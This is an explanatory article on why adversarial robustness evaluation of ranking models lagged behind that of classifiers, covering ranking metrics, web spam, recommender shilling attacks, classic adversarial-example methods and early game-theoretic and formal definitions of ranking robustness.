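# Why ranking models have had little adversarial robustness evaluation compared with classifiers

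## Ranking models, classifiers and the reported gap

A ranking model, or ranker, orders a set of items for a query. Rankers order web pages in search engines, products in online shops and pictures in image search. A classifier assigns an input one of a fixed set of labels, such as "cat" or "spam". Both can fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately changed slightly. An adversarial robustness evaluation measures how well a model handles such inputs. Researchers have run many of these evaluations on classifiers since about 2013. They started evaluating rankers later and have done so far less often, a difference that several papers published between 2018 and 2021 noted.

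### How a ranker orders a list

Suppose a user types the query "how long does cooked rice keep" and the system has five documents to order. The ranker takes the query with one document at a time, computes a numerical relevance score for each document, and sorts the documents from highest score to lowest. Human assessors have separately given each document a relevance judgement, here 0 for useless, 1 for partly useful and 2 for a full answer. When it sorts, the ranker has no access to these judgements, which are used afterwards to evaluate its ordering.

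| Position | Document | Score | Relevance judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: storing dry rice | 0.83 | 0 |
| 2 | B: food-safety page on cooked rice | 0.79 | 2 |
| 3 | C: keeping leftovers in general | 0.64 | 1 |
| 4 | D: fried-rice recipe that mentions old rice | 0.41 | 1 |
| 5 | E: history of rice farming | 0.12 | 0 |

The user sees only the order, which would not change if E's score rose from 0.12 to 0.40. *Are Neural Ranking Models Robust?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) therefore defines ranking as producing a permutation, or one particular ordering of the list. Five documents can be ordered in 120 ways, whereas a classifier with five labels has five possible outputs.

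Real collections are much larger than five documents. One standard test collection, MS MARCO, holds 8.8 million passages, and running a slow, accurate model on each of them for every query would cost too much. Search systems therefore split the work. A first-stage retriever picks a small set of candidates from the whole collection, and a reranker puts those candidates into their final order. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Neural Information Retrieval*, a survey of the field, write the score of either model in one general form:

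f(q, d) = g(ψ(q), φ(d), η(q, d))

Here ψ extracts features from the query q, φ extracts features from the document d, η extracts features from the two together, and g turns all of this into a score. A neural first-stage retriever usually leaves η out. This makes it fast, because the system can compute φ(d) for every document in advance and process only the query at search time. A reranker usually keeps η and compares the words of the query and document directly, which is slower but tends to be more accurate. The five documents in the example are the candidates that the retriever returned. A document that the retriever missed cannot appear in the final list, so an attacker who wants to promote an obscure page has to fool both models.

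Researchers commonly use two measures of ranking quality. The simpler is mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which is the average over all queries of 1 divided by the position of the first relevant document. In the example, the first relevant document is B, in position 2, so the query scores 1/2. A second query with a relevant document in position 1 would score 1, and the MRR over both queries would be 0.75.

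NDCG, normalised discounted cumulative gain, takes account of every relevant document and of how relevant each one is. One divides each document's judgement by log₂(position + 1) and adds up the results:

DCG = 0/log₂2 + 2/log₂3 + 1/log₂4 + 1/log₂5 + 0/log₂6 = 0 + 1.26 + 0.50 + 0.43 + 0 = 2.19

The best possible order puts B first, then C and D, and scores 2 + 0.63 + 0.50 = 3.13. NDCG is the actual list's score divided by this best score, 2.19/3.13 = 0.70, so a perfect list scores 1. Some authors replace the judgement y with 2^y − 1, which gives the best documents more weight. Evaluators often count only the first K positions and write NDCG@K. With K = 3, document D no longer counts, and the example's NDCG falls to 0.56. The cut-off reflects how people use search results, since traffic and clicks drop sharply further down the list, as Liu and colleagues note.

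### How researchers test a classifier, and the same test on a list

The adversarial test of a classifier starts from an input x with a known correct label y. The tester first fixes a limit ε on the size of the perturbation, the change to the input. For images this is often a cap on how far any pixel may move. The cap has a purpose beyond bookkeeping: it should be tight enough that a person would still give the changed image the label y, so that a different answer from the model counts as a mistake. The tester then searches for a changed input x′ that satisfies

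‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y

and repeats the search for every input in the test set. The usual result is the accuracy under attack, the share of test inputs that the model still labels correctly. Suppose a classifier gets 950 of 1,000 images right, and the attack finds a successful perturbation for 480 of those 950. The ordinary accuracy is 95% and the accuracy under attack is 47%. The second figure is an upper limit on the model's real robustness, since a stronger attack might have broken more of the remaining 470.

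How thoroughly a tester can search for damaging changes depends on their access to the model. In a white-box attack, the tester has the model's parameters and can calculate which direction of change to each pixel does the most damage. In a black-box attack, the tester sees only outputs, but can try many inputs and keep those that work, or train a surrogate model to imitate the hidden one and attack that. Search engine operators do not publish their models, so black-box attacks are closer to what an outsider could do. *One word at a time* (Raval and Verma, 2020) gives this reason for using only black-box access. A word cannot change by a small fraction as a pixel can, so testers of text models commonly limit the number of words that may change.

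The same test can be applied to the rice query. E's author adds a few phrases about cooked rice to the page, which is on farming history, and its score rises from 0.12 to 0.80. The order becomes A, E, B, C, D. The reciprocal rank falls from 1/2 to 1/3 and NDCG from 0.70 to 0.58. E gains three places, while B, C and D each lose one although their text hasn't changed. In the classifier test, changing one image doesn't affect the labels of the others. The ranking test also has no single wrong label to count, so a tester could report E's gain of three places, the fall in NDCG, or E's entry into the top three.

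Liu and colleagues define robustness for rankers in a way that is quite similar to comparing a classifier's accuracy on clean and attacked inputs. They average a quality measure such as NDCG@K over a clean test set and over an attacked one, and call the ranker δ-robust if the two averages differ by no more than δ. On the rice query alone the difference is 0.12, so a ranker that behaved this way on average would fail at δ = 0.10 and pass at δ = 0.15. In the survey's journal version, published in November 2025, Liu, Zhang and colleagues add that robustness is therefore not absolute and that the right δ depends on the application. A medical search service, for example, might tolerate a much smaller difference than a recipe site.

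### What the papers of 2018 to 2021 said was missing

The earliest and most direct of these statements came in July 2018 at SIGIR, the main research conference on information retrieval. In *Ranking Robustness Under Adversarial Document Manipulations*, Goren, Kurland and colleagues (2018) wrote that interest in the robustness of classifiers was growing, but "there has not yet been a study of the robustness of relevance-ranking functions". They cited ten works on robust classification and said that, to the best of their knowledge, their paper was the first to study the robustness of document ranking in theory and in experiment. Their claim concerned changes to documents, and their analysis covered rankers that work from a list of numerical features, the standard design before neural networks.

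Two years later, Raval and Verma reported that "little work", rather than none, had evaluated rankers through adversarial examples, compared with a large body of work on deep networks in vision and text classification. They also described a more basic difficulty, the still-open problem of how to design an adversary for a ranking model. An attack on a classifier has an obvious aim, to change the label, but Raval and Verma first had to propose an aim for attacks on rankers, which was to change a document's position.

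Wu and colleagues wrote in 2021 that researchers had paid "little attention" to the robustness of neural rankers, and claimed the first comprehensive study of it. Their statement that nobody had analysed the robustness of neural ranking models is too strong if taken literally, because Raval and Verma had attacked three neural rankers the year before, including two that Wu and colleagues also tested, DRMM and Duet. The narrower claim to the first comprehensive study is easier to accept, since Wu and colleagues compared neural rankers with older designs and looked at more than attacks.

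Part of the disagreement comes from the word "robustness", which had an older meaning in information retrieval. Wu and colleagues used a dataset from the Robust Track, a 2004 evaluation campaign, and cite earlier work by Voorhees that measured robustness by a system's performance on the queries it handled worst. Neither involved an adversary. Wu and colleagues kept that meaning and added two others, performance on unfamiliar kinds of query and document and resistance to attack. A researcher in 2015 could therefore have found many papers on robust retrieval but no adversarial tests like those being run on classifiers.

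All three statements come from the opening pages of papers that aimed to fill the gap, and an author doing that has some reason to make it look large. A count of papers is a cruder measure, but it does not depend on how authors introduce their own work.

### Counting the papers

The best available source on rankers is the survey by Liu and colleagues. They searched 21 conferences and journals and the preprint server arXiv for papers from January 2012 to July 2024. They included papers that defined or improved robustness in information retrieval, studied its foundations, or proposed an evaluation method or benchmark for it. They excluded papers not written in English and papers replaced by a later, extended version. Their chart of the results by year shows a growing literature.

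The literature on robust retrieval is still small. The journal version of the survey has 207 bibliography entries, many of them general works on language models, datasets or classifiers. If the survey cites every paper it counts, the total for robust retrieval must be well below 207. Only some of those papers cover attacks and defences, because the survey also includes work on misspelt queries and documents from unfamiliar fields. However, the survey may miss some attacks on image search, because its list of venues includes none of the large computer-vision conferences. Such papers could enter only through arXiv or a general machine-learning venue.

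Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, kept a running list of papers on adversarial examples as a whole. His reading list for newcomers (Carlini, 2018), last updated in November 2019, linked to it as an unfiltered list of more than 1,000 papers. The running list stopped in September 2025 at 13,697 entries, according to Waseda University's *New pages*, where a research group announced a continuation. By 1 September 2026, the Waseda University list had added 2,806 papers, which would bring the total to 16,503.

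That sum combines counts made by two methods. The Waseda group trained a simple text classifier on Carlini's entries and adds any new paper that scores 40% or more. Even a higher score doesn't guarantee that a paper is relevant. For example, the list includes a paper on using machine learning to detect SQL injection, an ordinary attack on web databases, with a score of 73%. The figure of 13,697 is therefore safer to compare with the survey.

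Even so, the two counts measure different things. The survey covers only information retrieval and includes robustness problems that involve no attacker, while the lists cover attacks and defences across all of machine learning. The continuation includes attempts to talk chatbots out of their safety rules, hidden triggers planted in training data, and attacks on robots. It also includes attacks on retrieval systems, so some work on rankers is counted in the lists. The counts also end more than a year apart, and neither is adjusted for the size of the research communities. If far more people work on image classification than on document ranking, one would expect far more adversarial papers about it too.

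The gap's order of magnitude holds despite these caveats. Carlini's list is at least 66 times as long as the survey's bibliography. If only one in ten of its entries dealt with a classifier, probably a severe underestimate, there would still be some 1,370 such papers, more than six times the upper limit for ranking models. In August 2026 alone, the Waseda continuation gained 226 papers, more than the survey cites in total. The counts don't show in which year the gap was widest, or whether it has narrowed relative to the size of each field.

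One figure avoids most of the mismatch because it covers only classifiers and dates from between the first two statements of the gap. In August 2019, Carlini wrote in *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples* that several hundred papers had proposed defences for classifiers, and that most of the defences had quickly failed. Thirteen months earlier, Goren and colleagues knew of no robustness study of document ranking.

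Purpose-built test data is also scarce. Liu and colleagues tried to gather all known datasets for robust retrieval into one benchmark, BestIR, and they list only four built for adversarial tests. The smallest has 1,279 documents and 31 queries. The other datasets in that part of the benchmark are ordinary search collections, or extensions of them, on which testers have to run their own attacks. *Robust-IR @ SIGIR 2025* (2025) describes the first workshop on robust information retrieval, which was on the programme of SIGIR in July 2025, seven years after Goren and colleagues presented their paper at the same conference.

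## Web spam research and adversarial examples for classifiers, up to 2017

People have manipulated search rankings for almost as long as search engines have existed. By 2005 there was a research field devoted to the problem, adversarial information retrieval, but its researchers worked mostly on recognising manipulated pages so that search engines could remove them. Few of them asked how much the worst change an author could make to a page would affect a ranker's output. Researchers studying classifiers did ask that kind of question, and from 2013 they developed tests that others could easily repeat.

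### Term spam and link spam

*Web Spam Taxonomy* (Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, 2005) defined spamming as any deliberate action meant to give a page more relevance or importance than its true value justifies. Relevance here depends on the query, while importance is a page's general popularity, which search engines inferred largely from links. Search engines usually combined the two into one ranking score, and spammers tried to raise both.

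Term spam targets relevance. Search engines of the time measured relevance with variants of TFIDF, which multiplies how frequent a word is in a page by how rare it is in the whole collection:

TFIDF(p, q) = Σ TF(t) · IDF(t), summed over every term t that page p shares with query q

In Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina's example, "apple" makes up 6 of a page's 30 words, so TF is 0.2. The word occurs in 4 of the collection's 40 documents, which gives an IDF of 10 in their simplified version, and the page scores 2 for the query "apple". If the page's author adds the word ten more times, TF becomes 16/40 and the score doubles to 4. Spammers who wanted their pages to appear for many queries pasted in long lists of unrelated words, sometimes entire dictionaries. Others inserted keywords at random positions in a copied news article, partly to escape software that looked for plain repetition. Spammers could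 hide the added words from readers by printing them in the background colour.

Link spam targets importance. PageRank, the best-known measure of importance, gives a page a high score if other high-scoring pages link to it. The total score of a group of pages Γ has four parts:

PR(Γ) = PR_static(Γ) + PR_in(Γ) − PR_out(Γ) − PR_sink(Γ)

The static part is a small amount that every page receives automatically. The next two parts are the score the group gains through links from outside and the score it loses through links to outside pages. The last is the score lost at pages without outgoing links. Suppose a spammer owns a target page and n other pages, and can also plant one link on each of m pages that belong to other people, for instance in blog comments. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina describe a structure that provably maximises the target's score. All n + m pages link to the target, the target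 links back to the n owned pages, and no page in the group links out.

This is very close to what researchers would now call a white-box attack, since the spammer knows the scoring function and looks for the best change within a budget. However, the budget reflects the spammer's resources, whereas the limit ε in a classifier test is meant to keep the correct label unchanged. *Adversarial Web Search*, a review by Castillo and Davison (2011), also reports a mathematical limit on the damage. Linking a group's pages to one another can multiply their total PageRank by at most 1 divided by the jump probability, the weight PageRank gives to random jumps between pages. At the typical value of 0.15, the limit is a factor of 6.7.

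Some ranking methods therefore had a worst-case analysis more than a decade before Goren and colleagues wrote in 2018 that nobody had studied the robustness of relevance-ranking functions. The earlier analysis doesn't contradict their claim, because PageRank gives a page the same score for every query and so doesn't measure relevance. The part of the ranker that compares a query with a document had no such analysis.

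Web spam was common. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina reviewed three manual inspections of web samples that search engines and researchers had collected in 2002 and 2003. The inspectors classed 6.9% and 8.1% of pages as spam in two samples, and 18% of sites in the third. Spam also ranked highly. According to Castillo and Davison, when Eiron and colleagues ranked 100 million pages by PageRank, 11 of the top 20 owed their positions to link manipulation.

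*Web Spam Taxonomy* appeared at the first AIRWeb, a workshop on adversarial information retrieval held alongside the World Wide Web conference in May 2005. The computer-science bibliography DBLP lists five full papers for the workshop (*1st AIRWeb 2005*, 2005). Judging by their titles, only one of the other four measured how a ranking method responds to manipulation, by comparing the PageRank that colluding sites gain from different patterns of links. The remaining three dealt with spam in blogs, pages that show search engines and readers different content, and automatic detection of link spam. AIRWeb ran every year until 2011, when it merged with a workshop on web quality.

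### The spam filter in front of the ranker

The usual remedy for web spam was a classifier separate from the ranker. In the method Castillo and Davison describe, human editors label a sample of pages as spam or non-spam, and a program extracts typically hundreds of features from each page, such as the number of words in the title, the amount of repeated text and the pattern of links. A learning algorithm then uses the labelled sample to estimate how likely any other page is to be spam. The search engine can delete the worst pages from its index or push them down the results.

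Researchers scored these filters like any other classifier. Suppose a test set has 200 spam pages and 800 legitimate ones, and the filter flags 150 of the spam pages and 30 of the legitimate ones. Its true positive rate is 150/200, or 75%, and its false positive rate is 30/800, or 3.75%. Neither rate depends on a query or on where a page ranks. A filter could reach 75% by catching spam that nobody would have seen, while missing the 50 pages that outrank legitimate results.

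In their review, Castillo and Davison warned that a method which classifies or demotes spam well does not necessarily reduce spam's effect on the results users see. Relatively few researchers had measured that effect, and they suggested two reasons. In many datasets, few spam pages rank highly enough to affect a measure of ranking quality. More importantly, measuring the effect requires a complete search engine, an indexed collection, queries and usually expensive relevance judgements, while testing a filter requires only labelled pages. Researchers had also not agreed on a measure for methods that demoted spam by changing the ranking itself.

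Shared data made spam filters even easier to test. An international team of volunteers labelled 6,479 of the 114,529 hosts in WEBSPAM-UK2007, a collection of British websites. Researchers competed on this dataset and its 2006 predecessor in the Web Spam Challenges of 2007 and 2008. The field therefore had a common benchmark by 2007, but it was designed for testing classifiers rather than ranking models.

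This division of labour helps explain why rankers were seldom tested. If a filter is supposed to remove manipulated pages, ranking researchers can reasonably treat the remaining pages as unmanipulated. Kurland and Tennenholtz (2022) wrote in *Competitive Search* that the vast majority of earlier work on adversarial search had concerned spam. They distinguish spam from legitimate search engine optimisation, in which authors edit real content to rank higher. Spam filters are not meant to catch such edits, so the edited pages reach the ranker. Good pages can also use forbidden methods. In 2006 Google temporarily removed bmw.de from its index for deceptive redirects, although the site's content was legitimate and high-quality.

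This explanation has two limits. First, it covers only published evaluation. Search companies kept their ranking features secret so that site owners could not optimise pages for them, and they may also have kept secret any tests they ran on their own rankers. Second, some published work did test rankers. Bian and colleagues, whose work Castillo and Davison review, studied the ranking of answers on Yahoo! Answers, a site where users voted on one another's replies. They simulated groups of users who voted for chosen answers and, in a second version, also voted against competing ones. Both attacks changed the rankings. Adding simulated votes to the training data made the ranker rely less on vote counts and reduced the damage. Research on image classifiers later made the same approach famous as adversarial training.

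### Fake profiles in recommender systems

Work on recommender systems shows more clearly that researchers did study attacks on ranked output. These systems suggest films, books or products, often as an ordered list, without the user typing a query. Many rely on collaborative filtering, which finds people whose past ratings resemble the user's and suggests what those people liked. An attacker can exploit this by shilling, which means registering fake users who rate ordinary items plausibly and give the attacker's own product the top rating.

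In *Promoting Recommendations* (2002), O'Mahony, Hurley and Silvestre proposed a definition of robustness for recommender systems and strategies for attacking them. In *An Evaluation of Neighbourhood Formation on the Performance of Collaborative Filtering* (2004), they treated robustness as a measure of performance, meaning that a system's predictions stay consistent when its data contain noise. Their experiments showed that fake users could raise or lower the predicted rating of a chosen item. In *Recommender Systems* (2005), they found that an attack could succeed even when the attacker knew little about the ratings.

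Lam and Riedl (2004), in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, ran attacks on a large set of film ratings. They tested two algorithms, one that looks for similar users and one that looks for similar items. Each attack added 25 to 100 fake users, who rated every film in the system to have as many ratings as possible in common with real users. In the simpler of two attacks, the fake users gave random ratings, centred on 3.6, to all films except those being promoted or demoted.

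Lam and Riedl questioned the practice of measuring an attack's success by the change in the predicted rating. If a user looks at only the top ten films, changing the prediction for the film in position 500 may have no effect. For example, an attack that raises a film from 2.0 to 3.5 on a five-point scale could leave it far below the top ten, while a rise from 4.4 to 4.6 could be enough to put another film on the list. Lam and Riedl therefore evaluated recommendations as well as predictions. They also suspected that a system's operators would not notice a focused attack, because it barely changes the average error over all predictions, the usual measure of quality.

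These studies specified an attack, set a budget of fake users and measured the damage, which are the main parts of an adversarial evaluation. Research on the subject continued, and Burke, O'Mahony and Hurley (2011) date its start to 2002 in *Robust Collaborative Recommendation*. Some studies also compared algorithms. *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering* finds, both theoretically and experimentally, that common nearest-neighbour methods are highly susceptible to manipulation and that two other classes of algorithm are relatively robust.

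However, a shilling attack changes the ratings from which the system learns, not the promoted film. The later attacks on document rankers mostly change the document, so methods and results do not transfer easily. O'Mahony and Smyth came closer to web search with I-SPY, a system that reranked search results by what members of the same community had selected for similar queries. They pointed out that malicious users could exploit this to promote their own pages, but this attack would also work through users' selections and leave the page's text unchanged.

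### Adversarial examples for classifiers, 2004 to 2017

Spam filters were among the first classifiers that researchers attacked systematically. In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi and colleagues modelled spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an opponent who adapts to it. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek tested an attack that added words typical of legitimate e-mail to messages that two filters had blocked. Adding 150 words or fewer got half of the blocked spam through without any feedback from the filter. When the attacker could send test messages and observe the result, 30 words were enough. Web spammers do something very similar when they add keywords to a page, but Lowd and Meek studied filters and counted the messages that passed them.

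Interest grew quickly once researchers applied the idea to images. Szegedy and colleagues, in *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (2013), searched for the smallest change r that would make a network give an image x a chosen wrong label l. They did this by minimising

c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l)

while keeping every pixel in its permitted range. The first term penalises large changes, the second penalises any answer other than l, and c sets the balance between them. The resulting images looked almost identical to the originals. Many also fooled networks with a different design or different training images, so an attacker might not need access to the network under attack. Biggio and colleagues published a related gradient-based attack the same year, in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, and tried it on handwritten digits and malicious PDF files.

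The search by Szegedy and colleagues was slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy replaced it with a single calculation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). Their fast gradient sign method is

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

J is the loss, which grows as the output of the network with parameters θ moves away from the correct label y. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives the effect of each pixel on the loss, and the sign function keeps only the direction of that effect. Every pixel then changes by ε in the direction that increases the loss.

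Goodfellow and colleagues explained why such small changes can have large effects. Suppose a linear model has n inputs with an average absolute weight of m. If each input moves by ε in the direction that raises the output, the output rises by ε·m·n. With ε = 0.01 and m = 0.1, that is 1 for 1,000 inputs and 100 for 100,000. An image has many pixels, so changes too small to see can add up. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the attack with ε = 0.25 made one network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images. Training the same type of network on both original and attacked images reduced this to 17.9%.

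The second figure was good only against that attack. Madry and colleagues, in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), stated the goal more generally. They trained the network to minimise its loss under the worst permitted change to each image:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The attacker tries to solve the inner maximization, while the defender handles the outer minimization. Madry and colleagues approximated the inner maximum by taking many small gradient steps, returning to the permitted range whenever a step left it. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the attacker could change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Their network correctly labelled 87.3% of clean images, 56.1% of images altered by the single-step method and 45.8% of those altered by a 20-step attack. They also published their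 networks and invited other researchers to attack them.

*HotFlip* (2017), by Ebrahimi, Rao, Lowd and Dou, applied the gradient method to text. Lowd had attacked e-mail filters twelve years earlier. The method represents each character as a list of zeros with a single 1 marking the letter. To estimate the effect of replacing letter a with letter b, it subtracts the gradient of the loss at a from the gradient at b, so one pass through the network scores every possible replacement. In the best-known example, changing "mood" to "mooP" in a news item changed the predicted category from "World" to "Sci/Tech". The correct label stayed the same, since a reader would file both versions under the same topic.

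### Repeatable tests and fixed collections

These classifier tests were easy to repeat, mainly because a tester can assume that the existing label still holds as long as the perturbation stays within its limit. This assumption is harder to make for a web page. If an author adds a paragraph on cooked rice to a page about rice farming, the page may have become more useful for the query, and the old relevance judgement may be wrong. Web spam labels were uncertain even for unaltered pages. Castillo and Davison report that agreement between human assessors was poor in one study (κ = 0.45) and moderate in another (κ = 0.56), where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

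Researchers on classifiers also used the same few image sets and reported the same measure, accuracy under attack for a given ε. A new attack that pushed accuracy on CIFAR-10 below 45.8% was clearly an improvement if it targeted the same network with the same ε, which was easy to check. Researchers on rankers had no agreed measure, and they would also have had to decide what an author may change in a document.

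Retrieval research had its own strong tradition of shared tests, dating back to TREC, the Text Retrieval Conference of the US standards institute NIST. A test collection consists of a fixed set of documents, a set of queries and the relevance judgements. This makes rankers easy to compare, but no author in the collection can see the ranking and rewrite a page in response. When a collection contained spam, filtering it out was a natural answer. TREC has used ClueWeb09, a collection of more than a billion web pages, since 2009. Cormack and colleagues built a spam classifier for it, published the resulting labels and were among the few who measured the effect on retrieval.

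The usual retrieval score is an average over queries, as in the robustness definition of Liu and colleagues. The objective of Madry and colleagues is also an average, but it uses the worst case for each image, while the retrieval score takes each ranked list as it stands. The average can also hide a serious failure on one query. If a ranker has a mean NDCG of 0.60 over 50 queries, and an attack reduces one query from 0.60 to 0.10, the mean falls only to 0.59.

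Researchers in adversarial retrieval knew that a fixed snapshot did not capture how adversaries would react next. Davison's AIRWeb keynote, *Potential for Adversarial IR* (2009), made modelling and predicting those reactions an explicit goal, with the comment "Not easy!" In 2022, Kurland and Tennenholtz still named evaluation as perhaps one of the main reasons research had gone little beyond spam. Commercial search engines keep their query logs private, and even with access to the logs it would be extremely hard to tell which changes to the web are responses to rankings. They also noted that published attacks had led to stronger methods in cryptography and neural network research, and that this had not happened in information retrieval. The studies they cited as a way forward used small ranking competitions, in which students edited documents after seeing how a ranker had placed them.

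## The first definitions of robustness for rankings, 2017–2018

The student competitions came from a group at the Technion in Israel that described web search as a game between authors. In 2017 the group published the results of a first competition and a theory of how authors react to a ranker. A year later, Goren and colleagues used the documents from that competition to test the first formal definitions of robustness for document rankings.

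### Authors as competitors

Most rankers follow the probability ranking principle, which Robertson formulated in 1977. It holds that a search engine serves its users best by ordering documents by how likely they are to be relevant. The principle assumes a fixed collection. Ben Basat, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2017), in *A Game Theoretic Analysis of the Adversarial Retrieval Setting*, examined what happens when authors change their pages in response to the ranking. Suppose a page has some sections on a popular topic and others with information found nowhere else. If it ranks low for queries on the popular topic, its author may delete the unique sections to make the page more focused, and users who need that information can no longer find it.

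The simplest version of their model has two authors and two topics. Two thirds of queries concern topic 1 and one third concern topic 2. Each author writes one page on one topic and earns the share of queries for which that page is relevant and ranked first. If both choose the same topic, the ranker randomly chooses which page to put first. The table gives author 1's earnings, then author 2's.

| | Author 2 writes on topic 1 | Author 2 writes on topic 2 |
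|---|---|---|
| Author 1 writes on topic 1 | 1/3, 1/3 | 2/3, 1/3 |
| Author 1 writes on topic 2 | 1/3, 2/3 | 1/6, 1/6 |

If both authors write on topic 1, each earns 1/3. Neither has a reason to switch, because topic 2 would also earn them 1/3, so this is a Nash equilibrium. Ben Basat and colleagues assume that an author's earnings equal the benefit to users, so users get 2/3 in total when they could have had 1. The price of anarchy is the best possible total divided by the total in the worst equilibrium, which is 1.5 here. No ranker can lower it in this example, because an author never earns more than 1/3 from topic 2. For two authors, the principle is therefore optimal in this sense as long as every page covers one topic and both write equally well.

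The principle stops being optimal once a page can cover both topics. Such a page is worth c instead of 1 when it comes first, since readers have to look for the part they need. The principle always ranks a page devoted to the query's topic above a mixed page, and the price of anarchy stays at 1.5. Ben Basat and colleagues propose a ranker that sometimps puts the mixed page first. With c = 0.9, their formula does so for about 29% of topic 1 queries when the rival page covers only topic 1. An author facing that rival earns 0.47 from a mixed page, compared with 1/3 from another page on topic 1. The worst equilibrium gives users 0.91, and the price of anarchy falls to 1.10. Users get a slightly worse answer to some queries, but the collection keeps more of the content that other users will want.

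Unequal writing skill has a similar effect. It can bring the price of anarchy under the principle arbitrarily close to 2. With two authors, tossing a coin between two pages of similar quality keeps it to 1.683 or less.

This work showed that a ranker can be optimal on a fixed collection and still do badly once authors respond to it, a problem that cannot be detected with the usual test collections. It did not measure how much a small edit changes a ranking. It also assumed that the ranker knows which pages are relevant and that authors know how the ranker works. A later game-theoretic paper, *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification* (2026), does not assume that authors know the true relevance of each document, but it still assumes they have complete information about the game, a setting it compares to a white-box attack.

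### The student competition

*Information Retrieval Meets Game Theory* (Raifer, Raiber and colleagues, 2017) dropped the assumption that document authors know the ranker and observed real people competing for high positions. Fifty-two students on an information retrieval course competed on 31 queries over eight rounds. Each student wrote for three queries, against four or five rivals on each. They started from an example relevant page and submitted plain texts of up to 150 words. From the second round on, they saw the previous ranking and all the competing texts, but the organisers never told them how the ranker worked. High positions earned bonus points towards the course grade.

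The ranker was based on LambdaMART, a strong method of the time that adds up the outputs of many decision trees. The organisers also penalised keyword stuffing, copies of other students' texts and texts too close to the original example. The competition's 1,279 documents include the 31 examples and 1,248 submissions. They form the smallest of the four adversarial datasets that Liu and colleagues later gathered in BestIR.

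First place changed hands often. No student won more than 11 of a possible 24 matches, and most held first place for at most three rounds in a row. Losing students gradually imitated the winners, and their texts became more like the previous winner's in the use of query words, the variety of vocabulary and the proportion of very common words.

Raifer and colleagues explain this with a second game. They treat a document as a point between 0 and 1, which could represent how heavily it uses the query words, and assume that authors expect the score to rise to an unknown peak and then fall. If a text at 0.2 loses to one at 0.6, the peak must lie above 0.2, so moving down cannot help, but moving towards 0.6 might. Raifer and colleagues prove that making the smallest move that could still win minimises an author's greatest possible regret, meaning the earnings lost by not knowing the ranker. LambdaMART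 doesn't have a single peak, but the students couldn't have known that.

The imitation was regular enough to help predict which texts would win. In rounds with a new winner, a classifier used only the changes made to the previous round's losing texts, with no information about the ranker. It correctly labelled 87.8% of these texts as winners or losers, compared with 75.3% for predicting that every text would lose.

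The stable outcome of this game depends on each author writing for a single query. Nachimovsky and Raiber (2024) prove in *Competitive Retrieval* that when authors divide their text among several queries, the game may have no equilibrium in which each settles on one document. Even when one exists, authors may not reach it. In an example from the paper, two authors competing on three queries take turns writing the best reply to the other's document. After three rewrites, they are back where they started, except that the authors' roles and two of the queries are swapped. A ranking could therefore keep changing even if no author makes a mistake.

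### Why the classifier definition fails for linear rankers

The competition showed how authors behave, but it gave no way to compare the robustness of two rankers. Goren and colleagues began with the definition of robustness used for classifiers, the size of the smallest change to an input that changes its label. They represented a document as a vector d of numerical features computed for the query, such as how often the query words occur in the document. A change v to these features has length ‖v‖, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

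A ranker gives each document a score instead of a label, so they replaced "changes its label" with "raises its score". The pointwise robustness of a ranker f at document d is

ρ_point(f; d, q) = min ‖v‖ such that f(d + v) > f(d)

For a linear ranker, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, this number is practically zero. The proof takes three steps:

1. The score is f(d) = w·d + b, where w holds the weights and b is a constant. At least one weight, say wᵢ, differs from zero, since otherwise all documents would have the same score.
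2. Change only feature i, by an amount ε, upwards if wᵢ is positive and downwards if it is negative. The score rises by ε|wᵢ|, which is greater than zero.
3. The change has length ε, and ε can be any positive number. No positive number is therefore small enough to be the minimum, and the robustness has a limit of zero.

With weights (3, 4), for example, raising the first feature by 0.001 raises the score by 0.003. Under this definition, the attack has succeeded, even though the document's rank may not have changed.

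All linear rankers get the same value under this definition, so the result doesn't show that they are fragile or separate good ones from bad ones. The definition works for classifiers because a label stays the same until the input crosses a boundary, but a score has no such boundary. For example, suppose a linear classifier with weights (3, 4) labels an e-mail as spam when its output is above 0. An e-mail with an output of −1 has to move by 1/5 before its label can change.

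Decision trees are a partial exception. A tree's output changes only when a feature crosses a threshold, so a tree-based model such as LambdaMART can have a pointwise robustness well above zero. Even then, pointwise robustness describes a document's score rather than its position in the ranking.

### Pairs of documents

A position depends on at least two scores, so Goren and colleagues defined robustness for pairs. Let d₁ rank above d₂. The pairwise robustness is the length of the smallest change to d₂ that lifts it above d₁:

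ρ_pair(f; d₁, d₂, q) = min ‖v‖ such that f(d₂ + v) > f(d₁)

For a whole query, they take the average over randomly drawn pairs.

They prove bounds on this quantity for linear rankers, but an exact formula also follows from the definition. Write g for the score gap f(d₁) − f(d₂). Changing d₂ by v raises its score by w·v, so d₂ overtakes d₁ only if w·v > g. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, w·v is never greater than ‖w‖‖v‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. The change must therefore be longer than g/‖w‖. Any length above this is enough if v points in the same direction as w, because w·v then equals ‖w‖‖v‖. The smallest change that swaps the two documents is thus, up to an arbitrarily small extra amount,

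g / ‖w‖

With weights (3, 4), a document with features d₁ = (2, 1) scores 3·2 + 4·1 = 10, and one with features d₂ = (1, 1.5) scores 3·1 + 4·1.5 = 9. The gap is 1 and the weight vector has length √(9 + 16) = 5, so the smallest change to one document that closes the gap has length 1/5 = 0.2. One such change adds 0.12 to the first feature of d₂ and 0.16 to the second, which raises its score by 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. The documents are then tied, and any further step in that direction puts d₂ ahead.

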